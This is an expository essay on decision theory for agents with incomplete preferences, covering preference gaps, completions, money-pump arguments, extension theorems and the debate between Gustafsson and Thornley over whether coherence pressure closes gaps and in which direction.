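# Does Pressure Against Exploitation Determine How an Agent Completes Its Preferences?

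## Preference gaps, completions and exploitation

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that makes choices, should act given what it wants and believes. The standard version assumes complete preferences: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. Ordinary choices often don't fit this assumption. Someone deciding between law school and a career in music may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. If she did, a small scholarship from the law school would be enough to make her prefer it, but she may remain just as undecided. Economists and philosophers call such preferences incomplete. Some of them argue that a trader could exploit her through a series of swaps that leaves her worse off by her own standards, and a few conclude that any sufficiently capable agent will end up ranking all its options. Even if they are right, that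 leaves open which ranking the agent will end up with, and whether the threat of exploitation determines that too.

### Gaps and indifference

An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it likes X at least as much as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y when it weakly prefers X to Y but does not weakly prefer Y to X. It is indifferent between X and Y when it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap between them when it weakly prefers neither to the other. An agent's preferences are complete when it has no preferential gaps.

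A single choice doesn't reveal whether an agent has a preference gap between two options or is indifferent between them. An agent with a gap still has to choose, and it may toss a coin, as an indifferent agent may. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that relabelling all the indifferences of an agent with complete preferences as gaps would make it no easier to exploit. If the distinction is to matter, it has to make a practical difference, and the usual test is how the agent responds to small changes in the options. Sweetening an option makes it slightly better in some respect the agent cares about, and souring it makes it slightly worse. A+ and A- stand for the sweetened and soured versions of A.

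An agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If one pot gains a bill, the agent prefers that pot, and if one loses a bill, the agent prefers the other. Because any such change creates a preference, the agent was indifferent between the original pots. The philosopher Elliott Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album, where the agent again has no preference. The agent prefers the egg with an added dollar to the egg alone, but it may still have no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album. If so, it has a preference gap between the egg and the album.

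*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, illustrates the reasoning behind the test. In its example, you can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, and you have no preference. Then you remember that the government gives free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not to relatives of avalanche victims, so saving your father comes with a small bonus. If the two rescues were equally good without the bonus, and the bonus makes saving your father better than it was, then saving him with the bonus must be better than saving your mother. Few people would accept that conclusion, and anyone who rejects it has to give up the premise that the rescues were equally good. The paper finds the same pattern in trivial choices. Someone with no preference between a picnic and bowling need not go bowling just because the tram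 fare to the picnic rises by ten cents.

Hare (2010) describes the attitude with sweetening on both sides. He prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and has no preference between A and B+ or between A+ and B. Gustafsson also takes gaps to be symmetrical in this way, so a gap that persists when one option is soured also persists under some souring of the other. He presents this as a substantial assumption, not as part of the definition.

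A preference gap persists under some sweetenings but not all. Most people would presumably prefer the egg if it came with a million dollars. Gaps therefore have a width, which one can quantify in simple cases.

### Completions

Katja Grace gives such a case in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). A creature does not mind whether it buys a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. Grace calls the creature indifferent, but by the sweetening test it has a gap, because it prefers thirteen blue balls to twelve but has no preference between either amount and one red ball.

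A weight fixes how much one good counts against another. Here, the weight w is the number of blue balls that one red ball is worth, so a collection's score is its number of blue balls plus w times its number of red balls. We can model the creature simply by supposing that it strictly prefers one collection to another when the first scores higher at every w from 10 to 15. It then prefers a red ball to nine blue ones, and sixteen blue ones to a red ball. It has no preference between a red ball and twelve blue ones, because the red ball scores higher at w = 14 and lower at w = 11.

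A completion is a ranking of all options, without gaps or cycles, that keeps every strict preference the agent already had. Setting w to 12 gives one completion of the creature's preferences, and setting it to 14 gives another. The two differ on whether to trade thirteen blue balls for a red one. A ranking that put nine blue balls above a red one would not be a completion, because it would reverse a preference the creature already had.

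Philosophers have used the fact that one set of preferences has many completions. Hare's decision rule, prospectism, advises agents with preference gaps based on the possible coherent completions of their preferences. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) examines the rankings generated by the set of all such completions. Such theories let an agent act without adopting any one completion.

A different reason for choosing a single completion is that the textbook ideal of a rational agent, the expected-utility maximiser, has no preference gaps. Its choices can be described as maximising the expected value of a single utility function u, which assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over its possible outcomes o, where p(o) is the probability of o, and the agent weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as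 high. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, which rules out gaps; transitivity, on which an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z; independence, on which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble preserves a strict preference between them; and continuity, which rules out options so good or so bad that no small probability of them could be offset. No choice of u can represent a gap because, as Bales and colleagues observe, of any two real numbers either one is larger or they are equal. If the egg and the album have the same number, the egg with a dollar must have a larger number than the album, which implies a preference the agent lacks.

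### Losing by one's own lights

The case against preference gaps is that they harm the agent, since failing to fit a formula is not bad in itself. The standard measure of this harm is the dominated strategy, a course of choices whose result the agent strictly disprefers to another result it could have had. A money pump is a sequence of offers, which the agent knows in advance, that can lead it into a dominated strategy. The agent must know the offers in advance because a trader who knows more than the agent can take its money whatever its preferences are.

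The best-known victims have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson imagines a new recruit who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the recruit prefers. After three swaps the recruit holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. (A recruit who looks ahead can escape this simple version, so Gustafsson builds others.)

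Gaps, by contrast, can permit a loss without compelling it. An option is permissible if the agent's preferences and choice rule allow it. The owner of the egg may permissibly swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg less a dollar, and so finish with A- when she could have kept A. But she could also permissibly have refused either swap. A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences compel the loss and non-forcing if they merely permit it, so this one is non-forcing. Gustafsson argues that a longer sequence of offers does force the loss, on assumptions that others reject.

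Finishing with A- when one could have kept A is a sure loss. An agent can also forgo a sure gain. Suppose an owner trades only when she strictly prefers the new item to the one she has. She never suffers a sure loss, because every trade she makes is an improvement. Now someone offers her the album for the egg and will afterwards offer the egg plus a dollar for the album. She declines the first trade because she does not prefer the album, so she keeps the plain egg when she could have had the egg plus a dollar. That too is a dominated strategy. Thornley points out in his reply to *Why Not Subagents?* that a rule which protects an agent when the last item on offer is soured may not protect her when it is sweetened. The rule is partly at fault, since an owner who looked ahead could accept the album to get the dollar.

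The difference between a sure loss and a forgone gain affects who would apply the pressure. A trader can profit from an agent's sure loss, and so has a motive to arrange it. A forgone gain need not benefit anyone else, though an agent that keeps forgoing gains may fall behind rivals that don't. Gustafsson distinguishes the two in his terminology, reserving "money pump" for cases in which the agent pays for what it could have kept for free.

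### From vulnerability to pressure

An agent that could lose in this way will not necessarily change. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, and he says he does not assume that money pumps are likely to occur. Predicting that real agents will become more coherent also requires a causal claim. Coherence pressure is any influence, such as reflection, training, competition or self-modification, that pushes an agent away from dominated strategies.

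Writing for AI Impacts, Grace lists conditions for the pressure to change an agent from within. The agent has to be able to detect the flaw, which may be hard if it lies in a logical relation among thousands of preferences. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. The prospect of loss also has to motivate the agent to change its preferences, and the agent has to be able to do so. An outsider with power over the agent, such as its maker, could meet some of these conditions instead. Grace thinks the pressure exists but, for all anyone knows, is often too weak to matter.

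Whether the pressure closes gaps is therefore in dispute. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that complete their preferences. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, denies that gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies. If that is right, such agents have much less reason to complete their preferences. Bales and colleagues concede that agents with gaps are open to money pumps, but suggest that an agent may be able to avoid them by making and keeping plans or by taking account of its past decisions. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed building gaps into AI systems as part of a design that would let people shut them down, and the design depends on the gaps lasting.

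### Which way the gaps close

If Wentworth and Lorell are right and every gap closes, Grace's creature will have an exact weight for red balls, but nothing said so far determines whether it is 11 or 14. Whether a gap closes and how it closes are separate questions. Grace hypothesizes that agents reformed by coherence pressure will tend to resemble their former selves with less internal conflict, so the creature is more likely to settle on exactly twelve blue balls per red ball than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin. This hypothesis keeps the result close to the original range of weights but doesn't explain why the creature would settle on twelve rather than thirteen.

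If a hundred copies of the creature started with the same range of weights and faced enough pressure to close the gap, they might all arrive at the same weight, regardless of which offers they met or in what order. In that case, the pressure would determine the completion, and someone who knew the creature's original preferences and the nature of the pressure could predict it.

The completion may instead be arbitrary. Any exact weight from ten to fifteen would protect the creature equally well, and the pressure ends once it has one. Even copies with identical experiences may settle on different weights in that range. In this case, the pressure explains why the creature has an exact weight but not why it has that particular one.

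The remaining answer is that the history of choices shapes the completion. One copy happens to buy a red ball for fourteen blue ones, and another happens to sell a red ball for eleven. Both trades are permissible. If each copy then avoids any trade that would combine with its earlier one into a loss, the buyer will not sell its red ball for less than fourteen, and the seller will not buy one back for more than eleven. This narrowing of an agent's permissible options through repeated choice is called trammelling. The agent ends up acting as if some gaps were closed, though it may still have them and have only stopped acting on part of them.

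These answers can be combined. Pressure might narrow the range to between twelve and thirteen and leave the exact value to accident. If the order of offers is a matter of luck, a weight that depends on history is arbitrary from the creature's point of view, although an observer with the trading record could predict it.

### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

How much these answers have to explain depends on the kind of gap. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, in which the agent has not yet ranked two options but may do so with more information or thought, from assertive incompleteness, in which the agent's considered position is that the two cannot be ranked. Someone unsure between the egg and the album because she doesn't know what the egg would sell for has a tentative gap, which an appraiser might close. The child who can save only one parent knows every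 relevant fact and still has no preference.

The sweetening test does not separate the two kinds of gap, since an extra dollar leaves both people as undecided as before. A sceptic could use this to argue that all gaps are tentative, that is, that the owner of the egg has an exact ranking but cannot tell what it is. Gustafsson's account of preference partly supports this view. Bales and colleagues object to completeness partly on the ground that finite minds cannot hold preferences over infinitely many outcomes. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one were to compare the options, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. On that view, a pair the agent has never considered need not be a gap. This answer does not apply to the child's case, in which the child has compared the options and reached no ranking.

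When an agent closes a tentative gap because it received new information, that information explains the direction, and coherence pressure only prompted the agent to look. With an assertive gap, there is no missing information to find. Any weight the agent adopts there goes beyond its earlier preferences, and the three answers differ on where that addition comes from.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. If coherence pressure determined how an agent fills gaps in its preferences between final goals, then whatever made the agent more competent would also settle part of what it wants. This bears on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal.

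## What the theorems on extending preferences settle

The threat of exploitation can determine how an agent completes its preferences only if some completions protect the agent better than others. Whether any do depends partly on which completions exist and what they have in common, and these are mathematical questions.

### Closing a gap in either direction

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order extends to a total order. This means that an agent whose strict preferences are transitive and free of cycles has at least one completion, however many pairs of options it leaves unranked. If there are finitely many options and, for simplicity, the agent is not indifferent between any two of them, the proof gives a method for building a completion.

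1. Pick two options, X and Y, that the agent does not rank, and add a preference for X over Y.
2. Add whatever transitivity now requires. X, and everything the agent prefers to X, must rank above Y and everything worse than Y.
3. Check for cycles. The original preferences contain none, so a cycle would have to use the new preference for X over Y and then lead back from Y to X through original preferences alone. By transitivity, the agent would already have preferred Y to X. But it did not rank them, so there is no cycle.
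4. Repeat with another unranked pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n options, and each round ranks at least one more of them, so the process ends in a full ranking.

The proof works whichever of the two options we call X, so the agent could have added the opposite preference in step 1 without creating a cycle. It could also have declared X and Y equally good. So for any single gap, some completions rank X above Y and others rank Y above X. The completions all share only the agent's original strict preferences.

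Szpilrajn's theorem also covers infinitely many options, but the proof then needs a form of the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory under which certain objects exist even if no rule picks them out. The theorem therefore guarantees that a completion exists without providing a way to construct it. Bengt Hansson later proved a version for agents that are indifferent between some options. In his version, the completion preserves both their indifferences and their strict preferences.

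### When a completion exists

The recipe starts from transitive preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that agents with gaps need not have them. In his example, a teacher knows her students' marks only as ranges:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

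The teacher treats overlapping ranges as equal. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to put Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks she can reasonably decline.

Her preferences still have a completion, because they satisfy a weaker condition due to the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if an agent that weakly prefers x₁ to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and so on down to xₙ never strictly prefers xₙ to x₁. A complete and transitive ranking that keeps all the agent's weak and strict preferences exists if and only if this condition holds. The condition is necessary because a ranking that kept a cycle of weak preferences containing a strict one would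 have to put an option above itself. It is sufficient because, when it holds, adding every weak preference that a chain of existing ones implies makes the preferences transitive without turning any strict preference into a tie. The extension theorem then guarantees a completion.

If the teacher keeps both of her judgments about Bob, every transitive completion of her preferences ranks Ann above Carol. She could work this out from those judgments, without meeting a trader.

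Bradley adds that Suzumura-consistent preferences are not vulnerable to money pumps. This is true of pumps that rely on a cycle, such as the one that exploits the new recruit choosing between professorships. The preferences of the Fabergé egg's owner contain no cycle, but they still permit her to trade her way down to the egg less a dollar. Removing the cycles from an agent's preferences ensures that they can be completed, but it may leave gaps and many ways to fill them.

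### Counting completions

Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and does not rank B against either. A completion can place B above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A. That makes five completions, or three without ties.

Now add B+, which the agent prefers to B but does not rank against A+ or A. Without ties, a completion is a way of shuffling the two lists together while keeping A+ ahead of A and B+ ahead of B. There are six:

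- A+, A, B+, B
- A+, B+, A, B
- A+, B+, B, A
- B+, A+, A, B
- B+, A+, B, A
- B+, B, A+, A

Ties add seven more completions, for a total of 13. In six of the seven, exactly one version of A is tied with one version of B. In the other, A+ is tied with B+ and A with B. The number of completions rises quickly with the number of options. If each good came in ten grades instead of two, there would be 184,756 completions without ties.

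But the agent can't close all these gaps independently, because an early decision can settle later ones. If it decides that B is better than A+, then B+ must also be better than A+, and both B and B+ must be better than A, so one decision closes all four gaps. If it decides that A+ is better than B, the other three gaps remain open.

### Completions for agents that face risk

An expected-utility maximiser ranks gambles as well as sure outcomes. Szpilrajn's theorem applies to gambles, but many of the completions it provides violate the independence axiom. The agent usually still has many completions consistent with expected-utility maximisation, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

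Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" whether one should treat the completeness axiom as valid, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a utility function that gives a higher expected value to one gamble than to another whenever the agent strictly prefers it, and equal values whenever the agent is indifferent. With finitely many outcomes, such a function exists if the preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a mild form of continuity: if y mixed with any amount of x, however small, beats z, then z doesn't beat y. Every such function gives an expected-utility completion. The details of continuity are easy to get wrong, and Aumann (1964) published a correction under the same title, in which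 he withdrew another of his theorems as stated and repaired it with stronger assumptions.

A single function of this kind ranks pairs that the agent itself does not rank. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences exactly. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states their result. There is a set U of utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers gamble p to gamble q if and only if

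Eₚ[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where Eₚ[u] is the expected value of u under p. The agent has a gap wherever the functions disagree about which gamble is better. The preferences must be reflexive (the agent weakly prefers each gamble to itself), transitive and continuous, and they must satisfy independence. Continuity here means that if the agent weakly prefers each gamble in one sequence to its counterpart in another, it also weakly prefers the limit of the first sequence to the limit of the other. The set U is unique apart from changes that make no difference to the preferences, such as rescaling a function or adding averages of functions already in the set.

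Leonetti shows that, for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, the result holds whenever the set of all outcomes is finite or can be listed in a sequence. For any larger set, some preferences meet all the conditions and still have no such U. McCarthy and colleagues find a similar failure in a more general setting and give an extra condition that rules it out.

Some functions in U may not be completions. Suppose Grace's creature has a utility function for every weight w from 10 to 15. By the formula, it strictly prefers a red ball to ten blue ones, because the red ball scores at least as high at every weight and higher at every weight except 10. At w = 10 the two options tie, so a creature that adopted that weight would lose this strict preference. (The earlier model of the creature avoided this by requiring a higher score at every weight.) Any weight strictly between 10 and 15 preserves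 all the creature's strict preferences. When U is finite, any weighted sum of its functions also preserves them if every function has a positive coefficient.

An agent may also have gaps in its preferences because it is unsure how likely things are. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, allows for both sources of gaps, with finitely many states of the world and finitely many consequences, including a best and a worst. If preferences are reflexive, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, they can be represented by a closed convex set of functions, each of which assigns an expected utility to each consequence in each state. (A set is convex if it contains every average of its members.) In Nau's geometric description, whether the agent weakly prefers X to Y depends only on the difference between them, and the differences it favours form a cone. Completing the preferences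 widens the cone to a half-space and shrinks the set of functions to one. A narrow cone fits inside many half-spaces, so an agent with a narrow cone can complete its preferences in many ways.

The average of two completions may value a prize differently in different states, even if neither completion does. Ordinarily, an agent's expected utility for a prize in some state is the probability of that state times the utility of the prize. Suppose one completion gives rain a probability of 0.2 and the prize a utility of 0.2, while another gives both 0.8. Averaging their expected utilities gives rain a probability of 0.5, but gives the prize a utility of 0.68 if it rains and 0.32 if it doesn't. Nau needs an additional axiom to represent incomplete preferences using only completions that value each consequence the same in every state.

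### Why immunity cannot choose among completions

Suppose an agent adopts an expected-utility completion before a sequence of offers begins. It knows the offers in advance, so it can work out which results are available, and it follows the plan with the highest expected utility. If it updates its probabilities in the standard way, it has no reason to abandon the plan partway through. The agent therefore never finishes with a result X when its original preferences ranked another available result, Y, strictly above X. The completion keeps that preference, so Y has the higher expected utility, and the agent would have followed the plan that led to Y.

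The argument assumes nothing about the utility function except that it keeps the original strict preferences. It works for every expected-utility completion, so a need to avoid dominated strategies gives the agent no reason to adopt one completion over another.

For example, the creature holds one red ball and one blue ball. A trader will offer it thirteen blue balls for the pair and, if it accepts, will then offer a red ball for the thirteen. If the creature made both swaps, it would have lost a blue ball. At w = 11, the original pair is worth 12, the thirteen blue balls 13 and the lone red ball 11, so the creature accepts the first offer and declines the second. At w = 14, the pair is worth 15, more than either alternative, so the creature keeps it. The creature ends up with different collections in the two cases, but in neither has it lost anything by the standards it started with.

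Each creature is protected because it uses the same weight for every offer. A creature that used w = 11 for the first offer and w = 14 for the next would accept both and lose its blue ball. Having a completion is enough for this protection, but it may not be necessary if Petersen is right about a choice rule he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, by Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), contains a similar observation about axioms in general. An expert might convince a policymaker that she should maximise expected utility, and hence have an exact probability for the globe warming by at least two degrees in the next five years. But the axioms don't determine what that probability should be. If she or any other agent settles on a number, something other than the axioms must explain why. Bradley makes the same point about individual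 choices. When an agent's preferences permit several options, other factors must help explain which one the agent takes, such as how the choice was framed, which option was most salient, or what the local conventions are.

Other pressures might still favour particular completions. For example, if creatures that own many red balls reproduce faster, high weights will spread. But this pressure favours owning red balls, and it would operate even on creatures that nobody could exploit.

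### How much the original preferences leave open

The completions of an agent's preferences may differ very little. The creature's completions disagree only about trades of one red ball for between ten and fifteen blue balls. Judged by any one completion, then, following another in a decision about a single red ball loses at most the value of five blue balls. If the creature's weights ranged only from 12 to 12.1, the loss would be at most a tenth of a blue ball.

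Even then, the creature's behaviour could depend heavily on the completion. If it can trade as many balls as it likes at a rate of 12.05 blue balls per red ball, it will end up with only blue balls at w = 12 and only red ones at w = 12.1. But under either weight, the other collection is worse by only a twentieth of a blue ball for each red ball traded.

When an agent's preferences have wide gaps, they determine much less of its eventual ranking. Suppose someone has no preference between preserving forests and composing music, however much of one she would have to give up for a little of the other. Some completions of her preferences would have her devote her life to forests and others to music, and both kinds would protect her equally well from money pumps. How far an agent's original preferences determine its eventual ranking therefore depends on how many strict preferences it had and how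 narrow its gaps were.

### A principle that does select a completion

Gilboa and colleagues prove a theorem that singles out one way of filling gaps in preferences. Their decision maker has a definite utility function, and her gaps arise because she doesn't know how likely various events are. She has two sets of preferences. Her objective preferences are those she could convince any reasonable person to share, and they may have gaps. Her subjective preferences are those that nobody could convince her are wrong, and they have no gaps. Both are preferences among acts, whose results may depend on the state of the world. A constant act has the same result in every state.

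The axioms are as follows:

- **Both sets of preferences** are reflexive, transitive and continuous, and contain at least one strict preference. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, it is at least as good overall.
- **Objective preferences** are complete for constant acts and satisfy independence.
- **Subjective preferences** are complete for all acts, but need satisfy independence only when the third act in the mixture is constant.
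- **Consistency:** if she objectively weakly prefers f to g, she also subjectively weakly prefers f to g.
- **Caution:** if f is constant and she does not objectively weakly prefer g to f, she subjectively weakly prefers f to g.

These axioms hold if and only if a closed convex set of probability distributions represents both her objective and her subjective preferences. She objectively weakly prefers f to g when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in the set. She subjectively weakly prefers f to g when f's lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as g's lowest. Economists call this the maxmin rule. The set of distributions is unique, so her objective preferences fully determine her subjective ones.

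A bet on rain shows how caution produces this result. The bet yields 100 units of utility if it rains and nothing otherwise, and the evidence puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6, so its expected utility lies between 30 and 60. The bet beats a sure 25 at every probability in the range, so consistency requires her to prefer it. Whether it beats a sure 40 depends on the probability, and caution then favours the sure 40. The same reasoning applies to every amount above 30, so the bet is worth exactly 30 to her.

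Consistency alone would have allowed any value from 30 to 60, and a principle of boldness, which favoured the bet whenever the evidence didn't rule it out, would have made it worth 60. Gilboa and colleagues themselves call caution "rather extreme". Under caution, a decision maker who knows nothing about the probabilities passes up an act that yields a gain in every state except one, where it yields a tiny loss. They regard consistency as fundamental and the other axioms as replaceable examples. One replacement they discuss is to require that her subjective preferences satisfy full independence. She must then maximise expected utility with a single distribution from the set, but it can be any distribution in the set.

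They also compare the two sets of preferences to legal standards. A criminal court often can't establish guilt or innocence, so it defaults to a verdict of not guilty. This default settles the case because the law already specifies which kind of error to avoid, and caution similarly presupposes a decision about which risks to avoid.

The maxmin rule is not quite a completion in the sense used here, because consistency requires it to preserve only weak preferences. The decision maker objectively strictly prefers the bet on rain to a sure 30, since the bet is at least as good at every probability and better at most of them. The maxmin rule ranks the two as equally good, so it permits her to give up the bet for the 30. Gilboa and colleagues accept this, arguing that nobody has proved the bet is better, since the chance of rain might be exactly 0.3.

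The theorem does not cover cases where new information arrives between choices, and there the rule has a more serious problem. An example uses Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn, which holds thirty red balls and sixty others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 90 units of utility. If it isn't, the agent learns this and then guesses whether the ball is red or black, winning 90 units if the guess is correct.

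Before the draw, if the agent plans to guess black, it wins with any of the sixty black or yellow balls, whatever their proportion, so the plan is worth 60. If it plans to guess red, it wins with the thirty red balls and any yellow ones, but there may be no yellow ones, so the plan's worst case is 30. The agent therefore wants to guess black. Suppose it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, updates each of its probability distributions and applies the rule again. The worst case for guessing black is now 0, because there may be no black balls. The worst case for guessing red is 30, because there are at most sixty black balls against thirty red ones. So the agent will guess red.

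An agent that looks ahead can foresee this. If someone offers to bind it to guessing black for a fee of 10, it will accept, because 50 is better than 30. But it could have guessed black for free, so its preferences have forced it to end up with less than it could have had, whatever the proportion of black balls. It could avoid the loss by sticking to its original plan or by revising its beliefs differently, but the maxmin rule alone doesn't require either.

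An expected-utility maximiser would not pay the fee. If it estimates that there are 45 black balls, it prefers to guess black both before and after learning that the ball isn't yellow. If it estimates that there are 15, it prefers to guess red both times. Avoiding exploitation therefore gives the agent a reason to drop the maxmin rule and settle on an estimate, but no reason to choose 45 over 15.

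## What sequences of offers rule out

Every expected-utility completion protects an agent from dominated strategies. But the offers that cause problems for agents with gaps may also push them towards one way of closing those gaps. Much of the debate concerds two short sequences of offers, which are simple enough to check for each completion.

### Souring and sweetening

Let A be the Fabergé egg, A+ the egg plus a dollar, A- the egg minus a dollar, and B the wedding album. The owner has a preferential gap between B and each of the other three.

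In the souring tree, the agent can keep A or go on to a second choice between B and A-. She loses only if she goes on and then takes A-, because she could have kept A, which she prefers. Her preferences permit both of these steps, but they also permit her to keep A or to go on and take B, so the pump is non-forcing.

In the sweetening tree, she can take A or go on to a second choice between B and A+. If she stops at A, she loses, since she could have had A+. She might stop because she expects she would take B if she went on, and she doesn't prefer B to A. But she doesn't have to stop, and if she goes on she will end up with B or A+, neither of which is worse than A, so this pump is non-forcing too.

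Now suppose she completes her preferences before the offers begin. Each tree contains two versions of the egg, so she has five completions to choose from:

| Place of the album | Result in the souring tree | Result in the sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Above both versions of the egg | B | B |
| Level with the better version | A or B | A+ or B |
| Between the two versions | A | A+ |
| Level with the worse version | A | A+ |
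| Below both versions | A | A+ |

No completion leads to A- in the souring tree or to A in the sweetening tree. In each tree, three completions lead to the egg, one leads to the album and one allows either. These counts don't show that the offers favour the egg, because the five completions need not be equally likely, and if the trader had soured or sweetened the album instead, three of them would have led to the album.

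The loss comes from combining two judgments. An owner who finishes with A- has treated B as at least as good as A, and then A- as at least as good as B. Together these imply that A- is at least as good as A, which she denies. An owner who stops at A because she would later take B over A+ has treated A as at least as good as B, and B as at least as good as A+. These imply that A is at least as good as A+, which she also denies. Each judgment fits some completion, but no completion contains both judgments of either pair, so the pumps penalise the combination and not a preference for the egg or for the album.

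### A pump that forces the loss

A non-forcing pump is an unreliable way to make money. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that a trader who tries the souring tree may merely swap an album for an egg. Gustafsson therefore looks for a sequence of offers in which an agent with preferential gaps has no rational way to avoid the loss. He starts with a principle of precaution that seems to protect the agent, then uses it to argue that she can be forced into the loss.

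In the souring tree, going on could leave the owner with something worse than A but nothing better, so Precaution requires her to keep A. Gustafsson's argument for this starts with the case where she goes on and then takes A-. That sequence is irrational, so at least one choice in it must be. It can't be the second, because by then A is gone and she has no preference between the remaining options, so it must be the first. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will do later, so going on is irrational even if she then takes B.

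Precaution fails to help when both branches contain a soured item, for instance when one leads to a choice between B and A- and the other to a choice between A and B-. But here too the trader may only swap one good for the other. The pump that forces a loss has four offers. The owner hears each one only if she has refused those before it:

1. She can pay a dollar to keep the egg and end the dealings (A-).
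2. She can pay two dollars to keep the egg and end the dealings (A--).
3. She can swap the egg for the album (B).
4. She can swap the egg for the album less a dollar (B-), or refuse and keep the egg (A).

Suppose she has no preference between any of these versions of the egg and either version of the album. She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which she may permissibly accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with B-, which is worse than B, and could not get her anything better than B, so precaution requires her to accept it. The second offer is then a choice between A-- and B, and she may choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to A--, which is worse than A-, and could not lead to anything better than A-. So precaution requires her to accept the first offer, and she pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept by refusing all four.

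Gustafsson lists the premises that this argument needs:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, or to go on in the souring tree and then take A-.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- If an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order and a sequence of its choices is irrational, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
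- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
- The agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account, at least where it can reach those choices without having been irrational.
- Gaps survive some souring on either side.
- The four-offer sequence is possible.
- If preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

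One can replace several of these assumptions with precaution itself, but precaution is open to doubt. Suppose the owner would almost certainly take B at the end of the souring tree, with one chance in a million of taking A-. If she were indifferent between A and B, that small risk would be a reason to keep A. But she has a gap between A and B, and a small difference need not create a preference where there is a gap. She may well have no preference between A and a gamble that almost certainly yields B. Gustafsson's derivation doesn't mention probabilities, so it doesn't rely on her being indifferent, but it relies heavily on separability.

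Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the owner must have some ranking of the egg and the album, without favouring any particular one. An owner who ranks the album above the egg will refuse to pay at the first two offers and accept the album at the third. One who ranks the egg above the album will refuse every offer and keep the egg, and one who is indifferent may do either, so none of them pays. The offers she actually receives could not make a difference either, because the last premise rules out her gap whether or not anyone offers her a trade.

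### A rule that keeps the gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that an agent can avoid the losses without closing any gaps. Under his proposed rule, the agent never chooses an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. If the owner goes on in the souring tree, she has turned down A, so she can't take A- and must take B. In the four-offer sequence, refusing to pay one dollar stops her from paying two, and refusing the album stops her from accepting the album less a dollar. She can refuse to pay and still finish with either the egg or the album.

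Thornley also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule would conflict with its preferences only if it preferred X to Y, so that the rule excluded Y, and preferred Y to Z. Transitivity would then mean that it also preferred X to Z, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

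The rule concerns only options that the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't prevent the loss in the sweetening tree, which comes at the first choice. The owner needs foresight to avoid that loss. Going on could get her something better than A and nothing worse, so she has a reason to go on, which a general version of Gustafsson's precaution supports, and she can do so without changing the gap in her preferences.

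Gustafsson objected in a comment that Thornley's rule was not new. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses it as the conservative approach, on which an agent sticks to a plan as long as it doesn't prefer to abandon it. He also objects that the rule violates separability. At the second choice in the souring tree, A is no longer available and nothing on offer is better than A-, so he asks why it should matter to the owner that she could once have kept A. Thornley replies that the rule protects her and never goes against her preferences. Gustafsson answers that this can't be the whole case for the rule, because completing her preferences would protect her too.

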